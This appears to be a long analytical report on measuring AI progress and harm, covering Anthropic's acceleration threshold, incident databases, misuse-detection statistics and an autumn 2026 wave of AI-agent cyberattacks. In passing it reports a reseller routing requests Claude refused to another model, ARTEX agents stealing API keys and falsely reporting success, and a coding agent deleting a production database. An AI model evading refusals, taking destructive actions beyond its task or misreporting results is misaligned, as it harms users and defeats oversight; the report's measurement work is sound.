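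METR's finding also weakens Anthropic's April argument that AI was unlikely to dramatically accelerate progress unless it could replace many senior researchers or had extreme skill in some central area. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and does little work fully autonomously. So a company can come close to a doubling while its models still make mistakes that no competent researcher would make, and such mistakes are poor evidence that the pace is normal.

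Anthropic changed its official position in the investor documents it filed before selling shares to the public, and Zinner compares three versions. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall pace and on the models it expected to build, not on observations of its current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects.

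Acting on a forecast shortens the detection delay but raises the risk of a false alarm, much like lowering the limit on a control chart. If the faster trend began in October 2025, the first visible bend came six months later and the decision thirteen months later. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in those thirteen months as it would previously have made in about 25. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when, and the material it redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models.

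On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The wait limits how fast a feedback loop can run and gives testers two weeks to measure a model before it is used to improve later ones.

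Anthropic has also promised its own analysis of its pace. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He wrote that Anthropic's analysis would follow "in the coming weeks", but the company does not appear to have published it by 5 December 2026. Until it does, outsiders have little more than a chart of the released models to work from. Anthropic first published its AECI scores only as a plot, so abstatisticalconsulting had to read the values off the image for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

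## Do rising counts in AI incident databases mean rising harm?

AI incident databases contain only events that somebody noticed, reported and filed. Their counts are rising steeply. Harm is probably rising too, since far more people use AI than two years ago. But we can't tell from the counts how fast, because press interest, editors' searches for incidents and changes of method also raise them.

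### How each tracker arrives at its number

Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database. Most are news articles, and human editors group all reports of the same event under one numbered record. The title of *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the head of the organisation that runs the database, gives the number of reports in May.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how its automated monitor works:

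1. Event Registry, a platform that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into events. The monitor takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated.
3. The models also label each article, and the event takes the most common label.
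4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones on file and merges any that match.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label each incident by type of risk, cause and severity, based on reports in the AI Incident Database. It collects no incidents of its own, so its totals rise and fall with that database's.

The AI Incident Database had reached record number 1828 by 15 November 2026. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,011 entries in mid-November, up from about 17,629 two months earlier, which is about 23 new entries a day. The record numbers in the AI Incident Database show how quickly its editors have been adding incidents:

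| Period | New records |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| 1 August to 15 November 2026 | about 210 |

Allowing for the longer last period, editors were adding records about 1.8 times as fast as a year earlier.

The two databases overlap less than one might expect, given that both rely on news. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined them in September with a third collection, AIAAIC. Removing entries in which AI had done no harm and merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of the roughly 17,600 entries in the OECD's monitor, 6,129 were incidents that neither of the other databases had. The other two-thirds were hazards, duplicates, events already in the other databases, or stories that did not qualify.

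### Why a count can rise when harm does not

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the path into a database as a series of filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. In simplified form,

recorded count = events × share noticed × share the press covers × share the database picks up

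Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen every year. If people notice 50% of them, the press covers 10% of those, and 40% of the covered events enter the database, the count is 20. If the shares rise to 60%, 15% and 50%, the count more than doubles to 45, although no share changed dramatically and the number of harmful events stayed the same.

According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reports of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Daniel Atherton, the editor who writes the database's roundups, told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. He also called all the reporting worldwide "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. With so much harm unreported, wider press coverage could raise the count even if harm stayed the same.

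**Language coverage.** The database added 109 records between February and April 2026. Atherton writes that some describe earlier events, because he had been searching news and fact-checking services in Southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. The older incidents include a manipulated video of the footballer Luka Modrić from 2023 and Bulgarian advertisements for joint-pain products from 2024.

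The next batch, records 1471 to 1592, was similar. Atherton lists incident dates between May and July 2026 for only 41 of the 122 records, dates earlier in 2026 for 31, and dates before 2026 for 47. Three have no date. He warns readers not to treat the clusters in a batch as measures of how often harm occurred.

Such searches add old Balkan scams to the 2026 total if the analyst counts incidents by date of entry, which makes 2026 look worse. If the analyst counts by date of event, the scams raise the totals for 2023 and 2024, so the later rise looks smaller.

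**Editors' capacity.** A few people do most of the collecting. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors submit articles they happen to read. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes eight years of work on a tight budget, with more than 5,000 reports annotated by hand. If there were more events than the editors had time to process, the count would level off while harm kept rising.

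Limited capacity to log incidents also distorts trends, depending on the starting year. The database took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to limits in data collection, not to a real decline. 2022 is a popular baseline because ChatGPT came out that November. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors have risen eightfold since 2022. If the database missed half of the incidents that editors would normally have logged that year, the comparable rise would be fourfold.

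*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that databases with different definitions may capture different types of events. The AI Incident Database includes near misses. The OECD separates incidents from hazards, but its headline total combines them. In about May 2026, the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so more than a third of its entries described no actual harm. The hazards listed on 12 November include India's funding of intelligence satellites and a US Federal Reserve governor's speech about jobs.

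A broad definition does not distort a trend as long as the definition stays the same. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques with language models. It is relabelling earlier entries to match, but until it finishes, the change of method may look like a jump in harm in comparisons of counts from before and after that month.

**Several reports of one event.** The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and may treat a later article as a new event. Stories about chatbots and suicide continue for months as lawsuits are filed and settled. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.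 Entries grew almost tenfold, but the rise from one case to three could easily be chance.

Press attention therefore raises the count in two ways. When a topic interests journalists, more of its events enter the database, and duplicates give each event more entries. The count can also understate harm, because each record adds one however many people were harmed. One record that the AI Incident Database added in November concerns a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. Another concerns a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan and injured nobody.

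Automated trackers make more mistakes as the volume of news grows. If the OECD's models wrongly accepted 1% of the 1,000 AI-related events they screen each day, they would create 10 false entries a day, equal to over 40% of the monitor's recent daily additions. If AI news doubled, the false entries would double too.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of its labels. Two experts labeled the same 10 incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then compared eight language models with the experts' agreed answers, and four of the models did worse than chance on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

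Clearer instructions brought the best model up to the experts' level on these 10 incidents, but the researchers had developed the instructions on the same incidents, so the result probably overstates how well the model would do on others. They plan to relabel the whole archive with a better model, which is the right approach because using the new model only for new records would create a break in the series.

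Errors like these matter most for rare categories. MIT reports that the share of incidents at the EU's highest risk level, "unacceptable", has risen every year since 2022 and reached 4% in 2025. The database has 362 incidents for 2025, so 4% is about 14 records. If 2% of the other incidents were wrongly labelled "unacceptable", they would make up about half of those 14.

### Late records and nowcasting

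Late records make the newest months look quiet even when editors do nothing wrong. Epidemiologists correct disease counts for the same delay by nowcasting, which means estimating the present from incomplete records. The simplest version is

estimate = incidents logged so far ÷ share usually logged by that age

If editors have logged 60 incidents for a month and normally have half of the final total by then, the estimated final total is 120. The table applies this method to invented figures as of the end of August, with the true count rising by five every month.

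| Month of the incident | Logged so far | Share usually logged by now | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 88 | 88% | 100 |
| April | 84 | 80% | 105 |
| May | 77 | 70% | 110 |
| June | 69 | 60% | 115 |
| July | 60 | 50% | 120 |
| August | 30 | 24% | 125 |

The uncorrected count falls by two-thirds between March and August, although incidents rise by a quarter. A trend test on the second column would show a significant decline.

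The shares come from older months whose records are nearly complete. For each record, the analyst needs the date of the incident and the date when editors added it. The incident date is often missing. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, and for the 865 with no reported start date, they used the date under which the database listed the incident. Some harms have no clear start. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped the authorities to wrongly accuse families of fraud. Nobody knows exactly when the discriminatory parts of the algorithm came into use.

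The newest estimate is also the least certain. August's 30 records could easily have been 25 or 35 by chance, which would have changed the estimate to 104 or 146, so the direction and size of the latest change are unclear.

A nowcast also fails if editors change their pace. Suppose they speed up and log 75% of a month's incidents in the time they used to take to log 50%. If the true total is 120, they will have logged 90, and dividing by the old share gives 180, so faster logging looks like a surge in harm. Deliberate searches for old cases, like the ones in the Balkans, also push estimates too high because they make past delays look long. An analyst who learns the shares from those years will divide recent counts by shares that are too small.

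At the May workshop, McGregor described a project that applied public-health methods to deepfake incidents, then said that nowcasting is possible but "also super hard". Even a perfect nowcast estimates only what the database will eventually contain, so it can't recover incidents that no journalist covered.

The OECD's monitor hardly needs nowcasting because it processes news within days. But it relies on news reports, so a 2026 lawsuit over a 2024 death can appear as a 2026 event.

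### Sorting harms by their share of coverage

Analysts can cancel some reporting effects by comparing different kinds of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) groups the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time and finds increasing, intermittent and declining patterns.

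If journalists cover every kind of AI harm twice as much as before, the counts double but the shares stay the same. This makes shares a better guide than counts when the whole field attracts more attention. They can still mislead, because they have to add up to 100%. Consider an invented monitor with three themes:

| Theme | Entries in year 1 | Share | Entries in year 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
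| Synthetic media | 60 | 30% | 240 | 48% |
| Privacy | 60 | 30% | 90 | 18% |
| Everything else | 80 | 40% | 170 | 34% |

Privacy would count as a declining theme because its share of entries fell, even though its number of entries rose by half. The OECD describes such themes as receiving "comparatively less coverage", which is consistent with a rising count. A falling share does not show that the problem is easing.

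Small themes can look intermittent by chance. One that averages five entries a month will often vary between two and eight even if nothing changes. Using shares doesn't remove reporting effects that are specific to one theme. When Atherton searched Balkan sources, he found many fake medical endorsements, which raised the share of scams in that batch. A theme's share also rises when journalists become more interested in it.

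### Dividing by AI news or by AI use

The OECD also divides its total by the number of all AI-related events in the news. In a January 2026 conference presentation, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while their rate relative to all AI events was stable. By September, the OECD reported on the monitor's website that the rate had fallen.

Dividing incident counts by the volume of AI news corrects for press attention only if interest in AI harm grows at the same pace as interest in everything else about AI, and there is little reason to expect that. In 2026 the news also filled up with stories about investment, share prices and new models. If AI news doubles and reports of harm rise by half, the rate falls by 25%, even if every extra report describes a real victim. The ratio measures how prominent harm is within AI news, not how much harm there is.

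Dividing incident counts by use comes closer to what most people mean by risk. This is easiest for self-driving cars, because companies publish their mileage. Waymo announced 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, so if the risk per mile stayed constant, its total number of accidents should also have doubled. The AI Incident Database added 7 records about robots, vehicles and other physical systems from February to April 2026 and 18 in the next three months. Growing mileage may explain part of that rise, but at least six of the 18 incidents happened before 2026, so delays in adding records explain part of it too.

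For most AI harms nobody publishes anything like mileage, and analysts have to estimate it. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm. They combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of the number of users:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
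| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

By this estimate, the average conversation became safer while the total number of bad responses grew. A regulator who wants to know whether safeguards work needs the last row, and a crisis service planning its staffing needs the second row.

The estimate depends heavily on one company, though. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that all chatbots respond as ChatGPT does and that the same 0.15% of weekly users raise the subject on every platform and in both years. The number of conversations appears in both of the first two rows, so it affects the yearly share only through the weighting of months. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes from OpenAI's own report that its newer models respond better. The incident databases contributed almost nothing to it. With rough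 allowances for error, the method gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use was falling, 10% that both were growing, and 32% that the data were inconclusive.

Trends in deliberate misuse are even harder to assess. Criminals do not report how often they try to use AI, and nobody counts the attempts that fail. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend in voice-cloning fraud only by dividing the number of incidents by the whole population at risk, which they regard as a weak substitute for the number of people criminals targeted.

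### Which claims the databases support

Incident databases are most reliable as evidence that a new kind of harm exists, because a few well-documented cases are enough to establish that. From February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database added seven records of failures by AI agents in software work. In one, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's production database while working on a different task. Developers can learn from such records what can go wrong, whether or not the failures are becoming more common per agent. But the records can be wrong about AI's role. Many of their titles contain the word "purportedly", and according to Booth, more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

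Claims that the mix of harms has changed are fairly reliable if the change is large. MIT finds that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents. Booth reports that since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

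If a category's share rose from 10% to 50%, its odds would rise from 1:9 to 1:1. For reporting alone to explain this, the chance that an event in that category enters the database would have to rise ninefold relative to other events. Changes in journalists' interests are unlikely to do that by themselves. A rise from 30% to 35% needs a factor of only about 1.3, which one editor's search could produce. A small shift in the mix is therefore weak evidence that the incidents themselves have changed, even when it continues for several years.

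Claims about rates are the least secure. Once someone has removed duplicates and hazards, a count gives a minimum for the number of harmful events, but growth in that minimum is weak evidence of growth in the total. The databases are weakest on slow or widely spread harms. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the harm never enters a database. Companies rarely fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' own filings disclosed fewer than 2% of the incidents. A flat count for this type of harm is therefore almost no evidence that the harm is stable.

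A tracker could measure rates better if it ran the same search every month over a fixed set of news outlets and languages, with fixed rules and one entry per event. Its editors could still add cases from elsewhere but would leave them out of the monthly series. The series would miss most incidents and still rise with press interest in AI, but it would no longer jump whenever an editor started reading news from another country.

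## How can misuse be tracked when offenders hide and detection changes?

Deliberate misuse of AI leaves traces outside the news. AI companies ban accounts, victims complain to the police, hacked firms notify regulators, and decoy servers log the attacks they attract. These records are closer to the events than news-based trackers, but each contains only cases somebody caught or reported. A count can therefore rise because misuse has grown or because detection has improved.

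### What each record catches and misses

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish regular threat reports on the abuse of their models. The reports cover only selected cases, so the number of cases in an edition is almost no guide to the amount of misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes them as the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse".

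OpenAI's October edition describes two covert influence operations, one traced to Russia and one to Iran. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts the operations used. The Russian operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, so even an offender's own records may contain exaggerated claims.

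Google's reports show how misuse can begin before it is first detected. In September the company had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November it described one that compares software before and after each security fix, works out the flaw and attacks it without human help. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Google found the system on an exposed test server. It may therefore have been running for some time before Google found it.

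Account counts are also a poor measure of misuse, because one account can serve dozens of users and one operator can be banned several times. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a reseller that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in a country where Anthropic offers no service. The reseller's software sent any request that Claude refused to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days with new identities.

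The American companies cannot monitor models they do not run. ARTEX, a free tool released in July 2026 that directs AI agents to break into computer systems, works with many models. According to an FBI alert quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, attackers mostly use it with cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If attackers switched to those models from Claude or ChatGPT, the American companies would record less misuse even though the attacks continued.

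Police records depend on victims, who may be too embarrassed to report a crime or may never learn that the voice on the phone was a clone. Regulators' breach counts depend on companies and leave out leaks that nobody discovers. Japan, for example, requires firms to report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. A single event can also produce many reports. When hackers broke into one supplier of personnel software, reports of leaked Japanese identity numbers rose from 334 to 2,052 in a year, according to The Japan News' *Personal Info Leak Cases Hit Record High in Japan in FY 2024* (2025).

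The number of reports to hotlines for child sexual abuse material can depend heavily on one reporter. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which was screening data it had gathered to train its models, so those reports reflect old images in training data, not images that AI produced. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, whose analysts look at the material itself, counted 13 AI-made videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. More intensive searching could explain part of that rise, but it is very unlikely to have increased the count more than 260-fold.

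Decoy servers, or honeypots, record attacks without depending on victims. They imitate real systems but have no legitimate users, so almost any contact is suspicious. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy network recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. Attempts against other technologies rose by about 80% over the same period. The AI figures count attacks on AI systems, whether or not the attackers used AI.

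Adding decoys would raise such counts even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same. Amazon recorded more than 100 million connection attempts a day in 2023 and now records about 2 billion interactions, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference comes from a larger network. The comparison with other technologies removes some of this effect. The median time before a new decoy receives its first attack on AI software is also useful. It fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. If attacks arrive at random, each decoy receives them about 11 times as often, however many decoys there are.

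Decoys work best against careless attackers. Ireland's cyber agency recommends them because current AI attack tools favour speed over stealth, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). If the tools learn to recognise decoys, the decoys will record fewer attacks even if real systems are attacked as often as before.

### Correcting a count for detection

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when a screening test misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. If P is the true share of accounts that misuse a model, then

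share flagged = sensitivity × P + false positive rate × (1 − P)

where sensitivity is the share of offenders that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Solving for P gives

P = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose 0.334% of accounts misuse a model and a detector flags 0.1% of innocent accounts. The company then raises the detector's sensitivity from 60% to 80%.

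| Per 100,000 accounts | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 334 | 334 |
| Offenders flagged | 200 | 267 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Total flagged | 300 | 367 |

The share of flagged accounts rises from 0.30% to 0.37%, a 22% increase, even though the amount of misuse hasn't changed. The correction gives 0.334% in both cases if the company uses the right sensitivity each time. If it keeps assuming a sensitivity of 60%, it will estimate that misuse has risen to 0.45%.

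When misuse is this rare, the false positive rate matters as much as sensitivity. If a detector flags 0.30% of accounts and has a sensitivity of 60%, the estimated share of offenders is 0.42% with a false positive rate of 0.05%, but 0.25% with a rate of 0.15%. A company would therefore have to measure the false positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. It would also have to remeasure sensitivity in every period, because offenders change their methods to avoid the detector.

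*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Chance cannot explain a shift that large, but the paper acknowledges that better detection may have contributed. Detection could explain the whole shift only if riskier accounts had become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones.

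That is a lot, but the sample was not random. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify. The risk score also draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could change the scores. They also conclude that the number of offenders is growing, but the shares cannot establish that because they describe only the mix within a chosen set of banned accounts.

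### Audits, frozen detectors and surveys

The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of all accounts, flagged or not. In the example above, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 33 offenders, and the estimate could range from about 0.22% to 0.45% by chance alone. Detecting a 20% rise in misuse with 90% power would take about 170,000 accounts in each period, too many for people to review closely.

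Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily where they expect to find offenders. Suppose the detector gives every account a suspicion score, and 90% of the offenders it misses are among the most suspicious 5% of unflagged accounts. A sample of 10,000 from that 5% would contain about 240 missed offenders, compared with 13 in a random sample of unflagged accounts. The auditors would also take a smaller sample from the other 95% and weight the results to allow for the uneven sampling. An audit still misses offenders who look innocent to a human reviewer, and it cannot cover services that keep no record of what users typed, such as the one used by the reseller of access to Claude.

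It takes less work to keep the old detector unchanged and run both versions on data from both periods. In the example, the old version would flag 0.30% of accounts in each period and the new one 0.37%, which would show that misuse had not changed. The two versions can disagree when offenders adapt. If the old detector's sensitivity has dropped from 60% to 45%, it will flag 0.25% in the second period, and misuse will seem to have fallen. A new detector trained on recent tricks may perform poorly on old data, which makes a rise look too steep. When the versions err in these opposite directions, the real change lies between their results.

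Crime statisticians avoid relying only on what police detect by surveying the public. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks a random sample of people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. In 2014 inspectors found that the police were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them. Recording improved, and police figures for violence more than doubled over the next few years, while the survey showed no such rise. The survey also finds that victims report fewer than one in seven frauds.

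A similar survey could ask people whether they had lost money to someone who impersonated a relative or an official. It should ask about the harm first, because victims often do not know whether the offender used AI. Measuring rare harms would take large samples. If 0.5% of adults lost money this way each year, a survey of 10,000 would find about 50 victims, with a margin of error of 14 either way.

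Where no one can run an audit or a survey, analysts can compare sources with different biases. Suppose each of three sources has a 90% chance of showing a rise if misuse has grown, and a 30% chance if only public attention has grown. If their errors are independent, three rises multiply the odds of real growth by 27, which would raise a probability of 20% to 87%. If the same headlines drive all three, they provide only as much evidence as one source, and the probability would rise to 43%.

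### The sudden rise of autumn 2026

In late November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-driven campaigns against government bodies and critical infrastructure. Neither agency gave a count that could be compared with earlier months. Japan did publish comparable counts, and they show both a slow rise and a sudden one. The monthly figures come from *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*, a news agency report, and the previous year's total comes from *Double Trouble*, an article on the same data.

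| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

Between spring and September, reports grew by about 16% a month. At that rate, there would have been 11 or 12 a day in early October, but there were 52. If the noise in this series is 0.3 on the log scale, as in the invented incident count, October was above the earlier trend by about five times the typical noise. No single month before October stood out, but a control chart that accumulates evidence, with the previous year's average as its baseline, would have raised an alarm by June. Japan's regulator did not publish preliminary figures until the end of October, however, so outsiders learned of the slow rise and the sudden one at the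 same time.

Reporting effects cannot easily explain the October jump. The duty to report began in April 2022, before this period. Greater public attention might lead companies to report small leaks they would once have overlooked, but large leaks multiplied too. According to El Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص*, five leaks each affected more than a million people in September, compared with 22 in the first 16 days of October. The more serious doubt is how many separate attacks the 830 reports represent, since a break-in at one cloud provider can force many of its customers to report.

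A private count also rose, but by less. The MM Research Institute in Tokyo recorded 193 incidents in October, 138% more than in September, according to TRT Haber's summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Japan had about half as many reported cases per person as the United States from January to September, but 43% more in October. Some of the surge was therefore specific to Japan, perhaps because attackers concentrated on it, so a worldwide improvement in AI tools does not explain all of it.

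The British figures are a poor baseline for the rise that the NCSC reported. The agency handled 89 "nationally significant" incidents in one year and 204 in the next, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives 80 for the year to August 2026. But in April the agency's head said that the rate was still four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, there would already have been about 130 incidents between September and April. The definition may have changed, or the figures may count different things, so the drop to 80 is not good evidence that attacks fell. The 2026 count also ends on 31 August, just before the reported rise began.

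American agencies have published even less that can be measured. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported "numerous incidents" on 30 November but gave no number, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that the FBI's December warning dates the campaigns from at least October. The FBI's alert of 13 November traces the use of ARTEX to at least August. These dates mark the earliest cases investigators have found, so the activity may have begun earlier. The warnings also rely on some of the same evidence. For example, the FBI's November alert repeats a private firm's count of ARTEX installations.

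A sudden rise is more likely than continued slow growth. Japan's count rose above its earlier trend by far more than noise would explain, agencies in several countries noticed a change within weeks of one another, and free attack tools had become available shortly before. The record is still too short to show whether attacks have settled at a new level or will keep growing at a faster rate.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

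AI agents certainly carried out some of the attacks. Between 3 October and 5 November, agents running on ARTEX sent requests containing their working notes to Amazon decoys that posed as AI services. The notes described a campaign to steal the keys that give paying customers access to AI models. The attackers then used the stolen keys to power more theft. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* adds that the agents may not have breached every target they listed. The security firm Check Point also found that ARTEX agents sometimes falsely report success.

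The internet-scanning firm Censys found 1,465 servers with an ARTEX control panel open to the public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured machines, which leaves roughly 815 that look distinct. Some of the servers may belong to legitimate security testers, and the count misses attackers who hide their control panels.

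It is much less clear what share of the extra attacks would not have happened without AI. *Double Trouble* reports only that many of the Japanese breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools. The NCSC and CISA found that attackers were using familiar techniques faster and on more targets. Cheap automation would produce this pattern, but so would more human attackers. State-linked groups with political aims could also have stepped up their campaigns at the same time.

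In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says that every attacker now probably uses AI in some way. If so, a count of "AI-enabled" attacks is a count of all attacks, and we cannot tell from its growth what AI contributed.

Comparing kinds of incident would be more informative. AI agents are good at finding exposed services and guessing weak passwords, but they don't cause a hospital to hand a document to the wrong patient. Many of the leaks reported in Japan are mistakes of that sort, according to *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*. If reports of such mistakes also jumped in October, companies had probably become more diligent about reporting. If only the intrusions jumped, more diligent reporting would not explain the rise. Investigators could then check what share of the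 intrusions showed signs of an AI agent, such as the one that took 94 actions without a syntax error in under 13 minutes on one of Amazon's decoys.

### Capability tests as an earlier signal

Attack counts rise only after attackers have adopted a tool, so tests of what models can do may give an earlier warning. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into and take over step by step. In an April 2026 letter, ministers told businesses that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months earlier, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. This means annual growth increased from 2.8 times to eight times. The rise that the NCSC reported began about five months after the letter.

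One case cannot establish a typical lead time, and the link is indirect. The autumn attackers mostly exploited old weaknesses, often with cheap models well behind the frontier. They gained a free tool for using such models. Capability tests are therefore most useful when testers run them on the models attackers can afford, with the tools attackers download. If cheap models trail the frontier by eight months, a result on today's best model gives about eight months' notice of what cheap ones will be able to do.

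A test also shows only what attackers could do, not what they intend or how well real defenders would respond. It can still support a forecast about the kind of attack to expect. In 2025 the NCSC predicted that, until 2027, AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques and would not create new kinds of attack, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. Attacks in autumn 2026 have so far fit that prediction.

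### New duties to report

Legislators have begun to require the incident reports that analysts lack. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems have a separate reporting duty. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has given developers of frontier models 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit.

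These laws cover only some misuse. Under California's law, a critical safety incident involves deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk, so an ordinary voice-cloning scam does not qualify. Developers also cannot report incidents they do not know about, and they do not know about most of what people do with downloaded models.

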